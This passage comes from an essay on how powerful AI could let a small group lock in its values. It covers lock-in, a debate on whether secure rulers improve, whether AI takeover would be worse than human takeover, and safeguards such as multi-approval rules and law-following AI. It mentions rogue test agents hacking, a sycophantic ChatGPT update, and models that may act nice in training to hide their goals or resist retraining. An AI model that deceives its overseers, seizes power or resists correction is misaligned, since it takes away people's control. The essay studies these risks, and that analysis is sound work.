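Finnveden and colleagues are confident in their arguments about storage and outside threats, but less sure that people can align AI and keep it aligned. However, they point out that lock-in requires only a relatively easy kind of alignment. The AI doesn't need to be smarter than a person, it can be slow and expensive because the dominant group can forbid better systems, and its values only need to be close to the founders' own.

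The twelve directors would be in this comfortable position once their program had stopped every other project. But the AI in these schemes has the open-ended goal of enforcing certain values, while theirs is task-limited. They could keep renewing its tasks, but their rule would still depend on their health and their agreement with one another. Or they could use it to help build a second, open-ended system, the kind they had originally wanted to avoid. Limits on the AI's tasks therefore partly protect against lock-in, but only while the directors choose to keep them.

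The other main assumption is that no outside rival remains. Before modern AI, the economist Bryan Caplan argued in a summary on the website Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states last only if they solve the problem of succession. While free countries exist, he argued, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind. Future leaders who do so see how much better people live abroad, and some lose faith in the system. Caplan developed the argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He thought the greatest dangers were technology that solved the succession problem and political movement towards a world government.

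North Korea is a difficulty for Caplan's argument, because the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice since 1948 despite having a rich and free country next door. Another difficulty is Anders Sandberg's analysis, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. That is plausible, because other members of the regime remove so many dictators. But the average may not hold for the few who become secure. Stalin and Mao both died in office, and their deaths changed their countries a great deal.

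MacAskill argues that lock-in might not need a single dominant power. Two countries could build AI to permanently enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify what the other's machines would do. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several powers could keep their shares indefinitely. But Caplan's difficulty would remain, because each population could still see how the others lived. A ruler might overcome it by designing the next generation, which MacAskill expects to be mostly AIs, to approve of the regime.

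According to Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls that much too high for a truly perpetual regime, and a later version puts the chance below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since a regime could last a thousand years and still end. Neither figure covers a group that fixed its values without running a totalitarian state.

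Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of that argument. He called his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it describes machines that nobody has built, and an untested institution may have weaknesses that its designers did not foresee.

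### Ten years, then twenty

A group could make its values permanent even if it took power before it had all this technology. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, which they use to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to never fall back.

Whether the leaders can keep power permanently depends on whether their risk of losing it shrinks over time. If the risk is 10% in every period, however long the period lasts, they have a 35% chance of keeping power through ten periods, which together span more than 10,000 years. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing power.

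These figures are invented, but they show why the point of no return could come early and go unnoticed. The leaders in the second case face most of their total risk in the first thirty years. Directors who postpone a handover one year at a time could start on the same course without ever deciding to rule permanently, if each extra year made them harder to remove.

MacAskill prefers "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because "lock-in" suggests that escape is impossible. In many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change course at any time but never do. Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in allows for such cases. They say a feature of the future becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run drops sharply. They are mainly concerned with the case where powerful people and AIs are left with a much narrower range of values than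 they might have had.

### Lock-in that nobody intended

By that definition, a group can lock something in without meaning to. In deliberate lock-in, the directors choose the values they want and try to make them last. In accidental lock-in, they settle an early question temporarily, but so many later choices come to depend on the answer that nobody can easily reopen the question.

Pólya's urn, a simple mathematical game, shows how much an early accident can matter. A player starts with one red and one black ball in a bag, then repeatedly draws one at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After thousands of draws, the proportion of red balls settles near a value that could be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The colour drawn first has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority.

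*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a similar process among people, AI systems and institutions. The AI and its users learn from each other, and both shape institutions, which then shape the next round of users. In this model, a population can settle on shared values that are worse for most or all of the groups within it. When the developer also gives the AI a fixed set of values, differences between the groups shrink further, even if people have little direct influence on one another. The model shows that this can happen but does not measure how often it would.

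Suppose a mining company asks the twelve directors to decide who may claim resources in space. They are busy with hidden chip stockpiles, so they rule that, for now, whoever gets there first may keep what they find. A few years later the winners are rich enough to resist any change to the rule. MacAskill argues that if star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could hold them indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a more principled scheme could still rest on a mistake. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that such an early event could put a very good future out of reach even if most people later wanted one.

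Mistakes of this kind are more likely when decisions are rushed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They point out that if events had moved ten times faster in 1962, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Decisions about property in space, or the rights of AI systems that may be conscious, could be just as rushed.

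Deliberate lock-in is easier to recognise than unintended lock-in, and its victims know whom to oppose. A temporary rule about mining claims looks like routine administration, so the few people who see its importance may have trouble getting others to take an interest.

### What a well-meaning group would lose

Even kind and honest directors could make moral errors permanent by locking in the values they sincerely believe are best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which people trained advanced AI in the 1960s, when many would have seen nothing wrong with moral defects that are obvious now. In 1954, for example, many decent people in Britain supported the law that made sex between men a crime. A well-meaning committee with decisive capability could have made that law permanent, and Parliament could not have begun to repeal it in 1967. Soares had this danger in mind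 when he urged directors to leave no fingerprints on the future.

Even if the directors' own values improved with time, a small group would probably lack someone whose unusual moral view turns out to be important. Forethought's 2026 essay *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many people should share power for this reason.

The essay's main model assumes that a small fraction of people want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing life, which the essay treats as the correct aim. It calls them bodhisattvas, after the Buddhist ideal of compassion. Equally rare rivals want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. Everybody else is content with a good life closer to home and will give up the distant resources for little in return. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value, or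 none of it if there are no bodhisattvas or rivals.

If *p* and *q* are the proportions of bodhisattvas and rivals among people in general, and *N* people chosen at random share power, the expected value is

p/(p + q) · [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

The table uses the essay's example, in which 1 person in 10,000 is of each kind. The last column adds another type from the essay, the destroyer, whose presence reduces the value to zero. It assumes that 1 person in 100,000 is a destroyer with the means to act, which is an invented figure.

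| People sharing power | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | about 0% |

A group of twelve does terribly in this model because it almost certainly includes nobody who cares about the distant resources. A very large group does just as badly if any one member can ruin everything. Forethought's essay considers that rather unlikely, partly because the others would probably foresee the danger and prevent it. It also lists conflict and difficulty coordinating as disadvantages of diversity. After weighing several such models, it estimates that the best group size is between 10,000 and 1 million people, if they differ as much as randomly chosen humans do.

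Diversity also makes it easier for people to fund things that they all value a little. Suppose each member of a group values a dollar spent on a shared good as much as one cent spent on their own private project. If everyone gives a dollar, each member gives up a dollar of private spending and gains the equivalent of one cent for every member of the group, so they all benefit if the group has more than 100 members. Twelve directors would therefore spend everything on their own projects, even though a deal among thousands of people would have left everyone better off.

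People who share power can also argue as equals, whereas a lone ruler may hear only from flatterers and obedient AIs. According to the essay, most of this benefit would probably come from adding the first ten to a hundred people. Having two groups that disagree, rather than one like-minded group, would also help.

The essay says that its numbers depend heavily on guesses. It also treats the view its author would reach on reflection as the correct one, which may seem circular. But rivals are as common as bodhisattvas in the example, so the results would be the same if the rivals were right. Someone who doesn't know which unusual view is correct therefore still has reason to want more than twelve people in charge. Colleagues from one company would also be much more alike than twelve strangers, so the table is probably too favorable to them. The essay does not discuss unfairness, which for many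 people is the most obvious objection to letting twelve people decide.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks this approach misses part of the loss. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), he asks readers what they would hope for on a distant planet they could never see or affect. He expects them to prefer a planet whose inhabitants hold many different values to one where everybody agrees, and concludes that diversity is good in itself. He admits that this appeals to a judgement his readers may already share and is not an argument.

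A reader objected that if one answer to a moral dilemma is correct, it seems odd to want some people to get it wrong. Directors who were sure of their values could use the same argument against letting the rest of humanity hold different ones. But Schwitzgebel holds that many dilemmas have no single best answer. Even where one exists, the directors' confidence does not show that they have found it, just as the confidence of those who supported the law that endangered Vassall did not show that they were right.

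### Things that ought to last

Some things may still be worth making permanent. A single war with sufficiently powerful weapons could end civilisation, so Finnveden and colleagues see a case for lasting bans on such weapons, as well as for lasting protection of basic rights. Some stability may also be necessary to stop a later group from locking in something worse. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people have approved, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

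If a group makes some of its values permanent, the hard part is limiting how many. Fear of worse successors cannot by itself justify locking in a whole set of values. MacAskill notes that refusing to lock in one's values can seem reckless because fascists might take over later, but a fascist government could use the same reasoning to protect itself from democrats. A permanent ban on a particular catastrophe is easier to justify, since people with very different values can all want it.

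Even a narrow ban needs someone to enforce it everywhere, and Caplan worried that fear of catastrophe would lead people to accept a world government that could become totalitarian. The ban also needs a definition of what it forbids that will still make sense in a century. If the twelve directors permanently banned AI above a certain size, they might forbid a harmless medical system and allow a small, dangerous one. If they let a later assembly revise the definition, the assembly could correct the mistake, but it could also exempt its own weapons programme.

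## Would secure, unchallenged power make its holders better or worse?

A group that could never lose power would have a very long time to change its mind. People who fear lock-in mostly assume that rulers would keep their initial values or get worse. In 2026 Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, argued on LessWrong that most people would get better. He was debating another forum member, cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, each strengthening his own statement against the other's, and they still disagreed when they published after about ten rounds.

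They discussed one ruler, or a few, with a loyal superintelligence. Both would rather that nobody built such an AI, or that it acted on human morality instead of somebody's orders. But Herd expects the first very powerful systems to be obedient, and in that case people may have to choose between giving a few people control of them and giving it to many.

### Why a safe ruler might improve

Herd starts with why past rulers treated people badly. Many were afraid, because a king who lost the throne could expect death or torture for himself and his family. Others were greedy. Russian nobles lived off the work of their serfs, and Herd thinks some of the worst abuses came from nobles close to ruin. He takes this to mean that they cared very little about serfs, rather than that they wanted them to suffer. (He admits that everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models.) The nobles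 also competed for status, partly through the wealth they took from their estates.

Rulers often had bad information too. In 1959 the party chief of the Ryazan region promised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he would triple meat production in a year. He did it by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which crippled the region's farms, and he killed himself in 1960. Herd suspects that under dictatorships, famines from mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though he says this depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler foresaw and accepted.

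Herd then argues that a loyal superintelligence would remove all four causes. Nobody could overthrow the ruler, machines would produce whatever he wanted, he would have no rivals, and the AI would tell him the truth. The ruler's treatment of people would then depend only on his own wishes. Herd believes that nearly everyone, probably including most psychopaths, wishes other people more good than harm, and that this ruler would give up almost nothing by being kind.

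A standard assumption in economics makes the point clearer. Suppose each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction. The ruler gives everyone else's wealth a weight of *w* and his own a weight of 1 − *w*, and he hands over a share *s* of all resources. He then wants to maximise

(1 − w)·ln(1 − s) + w·ln(s),

and his best choice is *s* = *w*. A ruler with a *w* of 1% keeps 99% of everything. But if AI had made the world's output 10,000 times larger, the remaining 1% would be a hundred times what the whole world produces today.

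Herd expects the ruler's first opinions to matter less than centuries of reflection, in conversation with an honest AI and with critics who can call him a tyrant but cannot hurt him. The ruler could ask the AI to flatter him, but he would remember asking, whereas people who deceive themselves ordinarily don't notice they are doing it. Herd's slogan is that secure power purifies, by which he means that it makes a person's values more consistent. This is good if those values were mostly kind and terrible if they were mostly cruel.

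For the people most likely to gain control, he puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99% and of a horrible one at 1 to 10%. He also says that he has spent limited time on the question, that his guesses are as unreliable as the intuitions he criticises, and that all of this is far too uncertain to bet the future on.

### A king with two countries

cousin_it replies that subjects have usually fared worse the more absolute their ruler's power was. His best example is Leopold II. As king of the Belgians, Leopold had to work with a parliament. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he had no such limits, and his agents' forced collection of rubber probably cost millions of lives. It was the same man in the same years, so his character cannot explain the difference.

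This comparison rules out a selection effect, but it does not separate the effect of power from the effect of profit. Leopold made a fortune from rubber, so Herd can blame greed rather than power. cousin_it grants that a ruler with superintelligence would not need anyone's labour, but points out that the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans either. Settlers did want their land, though, and abundance might remove that motive too.

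India is a more useful case. Famines killed many millions of people there under British rule, including about 3 million in Bengal in 1943, and cousin_it notes that they stopped after independence. The economist Amartya Sen credited elections and a free press. A government learns from newspapers where people are going hungry, and voters punish it if it does nothing. Herd hopes an honest AI could keep a dictator informed in the same way, but that would be enough only if the newspapers mattered more than the voters.

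cousin_it also doubts that existing people would get even their 1%. The ruler could create new beings that he liked better, or keep some of us and discard the rest. He could do harm while meaning well, for instance by forcing gay people into therapy to change them. And if several rulers competed, those who spent resources on their subjects would fall behind those who did not. Herd agrees that rivalry is dangerous, which is why he prefers one ruler, or one cooperative group, to several.

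cousin_it would rather spread AI widely and expects defences to keep up. If someone made a virus in a basement, someone else's AI would find a cure. Herd answers that this has to work for every weapon that anyone ever invents, and that the only way to be sure would be to watch everybody, which would put somebody in charge again. He later concluded that the two of them had largely been making separate points. cousin_it was warning against giving the AI to an elite, and Herd against giving everyone an AI that could take over the world. Both warnings could be right.

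### Comfort, status and flattery

One reader of the debate doubted that an easy life improves anybody, because people often examine themselves only when something feels wrong and distractions have stopped working. A superintelligence could supply better distractions forever. The reader imagined a three-year-old who got whatever they asked for and never faced a difficulty they hadn't requested.

More time helps only if the ruler doesn't first rule out asking whether he is treating people well. As an invented example, suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that he sincerely asks this, and a 3% chance that he does something final, such as ordering the AI never to raise the subject. He would then ask the question first only about a quarter of the time, however long he rules.

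The wish for status would also survive. Many people in rich countries are physically safe but still worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd concedes this, and accepts that people might have to celebrate a weekly holiday in the ruler's honour for a thousand years. But he thinks the simplest way to be admired is to treat people well. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled gas-rich Turkmenistan until he died in 2006, sought admiration without treating people well. He renamed January after himself and April after his mother, and put up a golden statue of himself that turned to face the sun, while in 2004 his government dismissed about 15,000 health workers.

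Herd could fairly reply that Niyazov was not secure, since he reported an attempt on his life in 2002. But no ruler has ever been secure in Herd's sense, so Herd could say the same of every bad ruler, which makes the claim very hard to test. A ruler also has to feel safe. Stalin had defeated all his main rivals by the end of 1929, yet his secret police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Someone that suspicious might come to suspect even a superintelligence that was protecting him.

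Honest advice doesn't help a ruler who won't take it. In July 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, an economic campaign that was already causing hunger. Mao removed Peng, purged people who agreed with him and continued the campaign. The famine killed at least 15 million people, and by most estimates far more. Herd's ruler would have an AI adviser better than Peng, but would be as free as Mao was to get rid of it. Herd admits that leaders tend to avoid people who raise painful questions and might tell an AI to flatter them.

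cousin_it expects rulers to reject any AI that second-guesses them, and cites the American government's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on Claude. The example is a little off the point, because a government that won't let a machine refuse its orders may still be willing to hear criticism from it.

An AI can also flatter people without being asked. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it praised users far too readily. The company had trained it partly on users' ratings, and people who tried it before the launch had seemed to like it. Herd expects this fault to disappear in more capable systems, since an AI that plans brilliantly must be able to tell truth from fantasy. That is a good reason to think the AI would know the truth, but whether it would tell the ruler depends on what its developers had rewarded.

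### One bad draw

Even if Herd's estimates are right, the case for a single ruler depends on how bad the horrible outcome would be. If that outcome has a 10% chance, the gamble loses on average when it is more than nine times as bad as the good outcome is good; at a 1% chance, the threshold is 99 times. The abundance that makes kindness easy would also make cruelty easy, and a sadist who could keep victims alive indefinitely might create an outcome bad enough to exceed either threshold. Nobody could remove him, and on Herd's own account more reflection would only make him more consistent.

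Herd thinks a small group would be safer than one person, because kinder members would dilute the wishes of a cruel one. This works only if the cruel member cannot take control of the others. Much also depends on who gets power. Herd thinks powerful people are only modestly worse than average, although he accepts that dark traits are more common among them.

### If an AI took power instead

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first posted in January 2025 and now available from Forethought in a revised version, Tom Davidson takes a darker view of the people who might seize power. He asks whether the world would be worse off if a person used AI to take it over than if an AI took it over for itself.

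If the comparison were between an average person and an average AI, Davidson would choose the AI. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often profit from selfishness. Developers can watch an AI constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson found the models of the time kinder, more patient and more honest than people.

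An average person would not take over the world, and neither would an average AI. Suppose that goodness follows a bell curve in each group, with people averaging 0 and AI systems averaging 1, but that AI systems vary more (a standard deviation of 3, compared with 1 for people). If only those below −1 would seize power, the people who did so would average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8. The AI systems that seized power would then be worse than the people who did, on average, even though AI systems as a whole are better. These figures are invented, but Forethought has published a graph with the same logic.

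Davidson then partly retracts this reasoning. Whether an AI seizes power depends more on whether it respects laws and other people's authority than on how good its final aims are. Training might fail to instil that respect and still give the AI decent aims, so a takeover would be only moderate evidence that its aims were bad.

He thinks people who seize power are likely to be self-obsessed and high in dark personality traits, and that they may be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks an AI is much less likely to be. Like Herd, he allows that such a person might behave better once secure, because much cruelty serves a practical purpose. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid enormous blunders, though a person who followed AI advice could avoid them too. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

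Davidson's argument is mainly about people who grab power. The twelve directors of the invented company might instead gain it without planning to. The selection effect would then be weaker, although they would still have competed for their jobs.

Davidson acknowledges a weakness in his case for AI. Developers increasingly train models on long tasks that a computer grades automatically, which rewards getting things done more than being kind. An AI driven mainly to get things done might fill the future with efficient activity of no value to anyone. Responding to the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger thought Davidson was right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it is hard, and he expected the new training methods to make it hard. Another reader argued that a sufficiently clever AI would behave well in training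 whatever its goals, because good behaviour is rewarded, so its niceness is weak evidence of what those goals are.

The models have also changed since Davidson wrote. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions that hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents carried out a hack in July 2026. The hack makes it harder to accept a general description of AI systems as nice and cooperative, though it doesn't show that the agents were cruel.

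One reader raised a separate objection, that an AI takeover is more likely than a human one to end in human extinction. Almost nobody wants everyone else dead, and most of what people want beyond physical comfort, such as being loved or feared, has to come from other people. A second reader replied that past conquerors needed followers, so nobody knows what a ruler would do if he could replace them all with machines that were better company. The second reader also thought a small population living at a tyrant's mercy was hardly better than extinction. The first thought it was far better, because survivors might one day live under something else. That is less likely if the tyrant has made his rule permanent.

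### Giving decisions to AI by choice

People could also voluntarily give power to an AI. Some writers call this "handover" too, although the twelve directors would be yielding power to a wider human process rather than to a machine. AI executives argued publicly about giving power to an AI in November 2026.

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also listed earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, including one from February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine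 human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman had recently supported keeping people in control.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026), he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but said he had mixed views on letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its report.

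Accounts of the reply differ. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, writes that Amodei pointed to his earlier essays and interviews, while The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks. Both could be true if he cited the statements that supported him and left out the ones Mills had listed. As Castro points out, Amodei's stated position is close to that of Altman, who had also called a gradual handover of society to AI a "terrible idea" that month.

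Some people openly defend the view that people should yield. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once we had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

If the AI belonged to the twelve directors, they would be the ones who had to be satisfied. Handing power to an AI would spare the world centuries of their rule, but the outcome would still depend on their honesty and judgement when they chose the AI and declared it fit to govern. Teslo's question about consent also applies to Herd's ruler. People who lived well under a kind dictator would still have had no say in how they were ruled, and someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves would object even if Herd's 99% were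 exact.

### What could be tested

No experiment will settle that last disagreement, because it is about values, but several of the others are about facts. Herd thinks security makes people more generous, while cousin_it points to preventable homelessness in rich countries as a sign that the effect is small. Lotteries give money to people at random, so researchers could compare how much large winners and other players give to strangers ten years later. Winning a lottery is very different from having an emperor's power, but if the winners did not become more generous, Herd's argument would lose one of its main supports.

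Historians could also compare how dictators behaved before and after their allies lost the means to remove them. Stalin's record counts against Herd, but a few dozen cases would be much better evidence than one. If killings usually fell once a ruler was safe from his own circle, that would support the idea that fear causes cruelty.

The question of advice may be the easiest to study. Researchers could give several hundred people an AI adviser for a year, with a setting for how bluntly it criticises them, and see how many turn the setting down after it tells them something painful about their conduct. Heads of companies would be more informative subjects than students, because they are used to choosing who advises them.

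Finding out what an AI would do with power is harder. In the discussion of Davidson's piece, one reader asked whether anyone had evidence that Claude would become less nice if convinced it had taken over the world. Developers can test this. A bad result would be alarming, but a good one would be weaker evidence, because a model capable of taking over might also recognise the test.

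## What could hold the directors to their stated aims?

No test will show in advance how a particular group of directors would behave once its power was secure, so most proposed safeguards limit what the directors can do, whatever their character. A more far-reaching proposal is that no small group should plan for such power at all. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argued that a company does harm merely by intending to shut down everyone else's AI projects by force, years before it has the means.

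The harm begins with hiring, because a company with this plan needs staff who are willing to sabotage or threaten other organisations, or at least to tolerate it. Other organisations notice the hostility and stop cooperating. As the company grows and its staff no longer all know one another, they start to distrust colleagues too, and a recruit who questions the plan looks like a possible traitor. If the company builds something powerful, the staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch's follow-up, adds that the chief executive should be nervous as well, because an employee who would break into a rival's computers for the greater good might also leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

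Rivals will hear of the plan, if only because people change jobs. They will then fear an attack on their equipment, and perhaps on themselves, so they will hurry to build decisive AI first and take more risks with safety. OpenAI's history suggests that suspicion alone can have this effect. Google had announced no plan to seize power, but fear of what it might do with AI helped persuade OpenAI's founders to start a competitor.

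Critch's claims about such a company are predictions rather than data, and he says that the successful laboratories of 2022 did not seem to hold this philosophy. His point about hiring still adds usefully to the evidence on who seeks power. Soares's plan, in which the directors first end the danger and then give up their power, would appeal to idealists, but also to people who were interested in the first step and not the second.

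### Sharing the job among many institutions

Critch agrees that humanity should have some way to shut down an out-of-control AI, such as devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse without hurting anyone. But he objects to AI companies planning to build and use them. He argues that long before a company has decisive capability, it will probably have other surprising abilities that it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help to regulate AI, so the company doesn't have to act alone at the last minute.

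The follow-up post describes how they might together make the whole internet much more secure and build a network of pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one company imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. In Critch's version, several states and companies each design, make or install a part of it. The change happens gradually, which leaves time to notice mistakes, and nobody has to trust a single laboratory.

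This would protect fairly well against factional capture and coercion, because anyone who took over or threatened one participant would get only one part of the system. It would also help against drift, since participants with different interests are unlikely to excuse one another's delays. Lock-in is harder to judge. A treaty among many governments can be very hard to amend, even when most of them regret it.

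Yudkowsky replied to the post by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused to be monitored. He thought the proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. Dividing up the construction work leaves open who decides to fire. Requiring every participant to agree would let one government block action against its own rogue project, while letting any participant act alone would make the system's safety depend on the least careful one.

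Other readers doubted that the process could start in time. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that calling something the United Nations' job is useless if nobody can make the United Nations care. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, almost 25 years after the first atomic bomb, and by then five countries had the weapon. If AI were speeding up research tenfold, even two years of negotiation would allow twenty years' worth of ordinary progress.

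It has become easier to make institutions care. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint, because they thought they could not safely slow the race on their own. Two months later, governments stated in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. This is very close to Critch's position. But it is much harder to agree on whose inspectors may enter whose data centres than to agree that everyone must help, so the objection about speed remains serious.

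Another reader suggested treating the choice as a matter of degree. The less political support a group has, the more powerful the technology it needs to change the world. On this view, directors who won allies could rely on a weaker AI, which would also be easier to make safe.

### Three approvals out of five

Requiring several people to approve each important order is an obvious protection, whoever ends up directing a powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend this for access to AI systems without guardrails. They would also send orders to military AI through several senior officials, possibly with a veto for judges.

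Suppose the invented company gives five of its directors the power to approve major orders. In a given year each has a 20% chance of giving in to somebody's threats, independently of the others. If one particular director could give orders alone, the risk of a forced order would be 20%. If any three of the five must approve, at least three have to give in, and the chance of that is

10 · (0.2)³(0.8)² + 5 · (0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

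The 10 and the 5 are the number of ways to choose which three, or which four, of the directors give in.

Most of this improvement depends on assuming that the directors face separate threats. A court order addressed to the company, or a foreign government's threat to bomb it, reaches all five at once. If that were the only kind of threat, and it had a 20% chance of succeeding, the risk would return to 20% no matter how many approvals the rule required.

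In practice, the directors would face a mixture of shared and separate dangers. The table's third column assumes a 10% chance of pressure that makes all five give in together, plus enough separate danger to keep each director's total chance of giving in at 20%. The last column gives the chance that directors under separate threats could block an order that the others wanted.

| Approvals needed | Forced order, separate threats | Forced order, half the danger shared | Blocked order, separate threats |
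|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 67% | 50% | 0.03% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 11% | 5.8% |
| All 5 | 0.03% | 10% | 67% |

Requiring five approvals for an order instead of three adds little protection when much of the danger is common to all the directors, and it makes orders far easier to block. The handover of power is also an order, so if it needs all five approvals, a single director who has been threatened, or who would rather stay, can keep the whole group in power. The company could require more approvals for giving the AI new powers than for handing over power.

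The internet's address system has used a similar rule since 2010. Engineers can use the master key that protects the system only when at least three of seven trusted volunteers are present with their own keys to the equipment. The volunteers come from different countries, which makes it harder for any one government to pressure them all. In February 2020, a safe that would not open delayed a session for a few days until a locksmith drilled it, but the schedule had enough slack that the delay did no harm.

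Approvals do less against a faction, because its members recruit one another and so don't fail independently. They do almost nothing against drift, because five colleagues who all underestimate the danger they pose will all sign the order to stay in power another year. It would help more if some of the five worked for other institutions, lived under other governments and gained nothing from a delay.

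### AI that refuses some orders

Another approach is to have the AI itself refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people they work for order them not to. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to their employer and break the law whenever it was useful. The threat of prison deters many human henchmen but not an AI, so its designers have to build in respect for the law.

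Cotra similarly proposes a law requiring AI companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. It would also require internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise.

In the invented case, such an AI would repair the company's own network and probably draw up the list of training sites. It would refuse to install the program that halts other people's training runs, because breaking into their computers is a crime in most countries. The directors would never get decisive control over other AI projects unless a government authorised the installation. Law-following AI thus strongly protects against company directors who act alone, though people who think only a pivotal act can save the world will see this as a drawback.

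Requiring AI to follow the law offers less protection against a head of government, who may be able to change it. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The police had already arrested many of the Communist deputies, and armed Nazis surrounded the building. An AI that followed German law would have had to decide whether that vote was valid, and the courts that might have guided it were about to lose their independence. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how AI should interpret the law when parties make contradictory claims. They also note that some preparations for a coup may be legal, including putting a secret loyalty into a model, so developers would have to forbid these separately.

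Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude sets out how the company wants its general-access models to behave. It asks Claude to refuse to help people seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the order is legal or comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by methods widely seen as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

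This would restore part of the human check that AI threatens to remove, and it would protect against a faction or a coercer as well as the company's leaders. But the constitution also gives very high priority to human oversight. Claude may decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist if Anthropic decides through its legitimate processes to stop or retrain it. Anthropic's reason is that Claude's values may be flawed without anyone knowing, in which case a model that fought retraining would be very dangerous. So if Claude refuses the directors' order, they can start training a more obliging model.

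Retraining takes time, computers and usually other people, some of whom may object or tell a journalist. If an AI refuses an order, the directors have to take a deliberate step that leaves records. This is a real obstacle to a director who is acting on impulse or wants to keep the order secret from colleagues, though a much smaller one if AI does the retraining.

An AI that would refuse to help with misuse also has to recognise it. A task-limited system that receives the directors' orders one at a time may not detect a problem with any of them. Davidson and colleagues observe that some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions, and that much of it resembles legitimate work. Lobbying, for example, is legal, and an AI has to find security holes before anyone can repair them. They therefore recommend logging users' requests and reviewing them later for patterns. If the reviewers report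 to the directors, however, the directors will learn the findings first.

### Selling the best model to everyone

Refusals leave the AI under the directors' control, but several proposals would give other people equally good AI. Cotra suggests a law requiring any company that uses a model internally to let anyone buy it. The police, rival companies and newspapers would then have AI as good as the directors', and everybody could see how capable it was. Cotra also considers keeping several companies level with one another, but thinks this would be hard to do precisely and that a tighter race would leave companies less time for safety.

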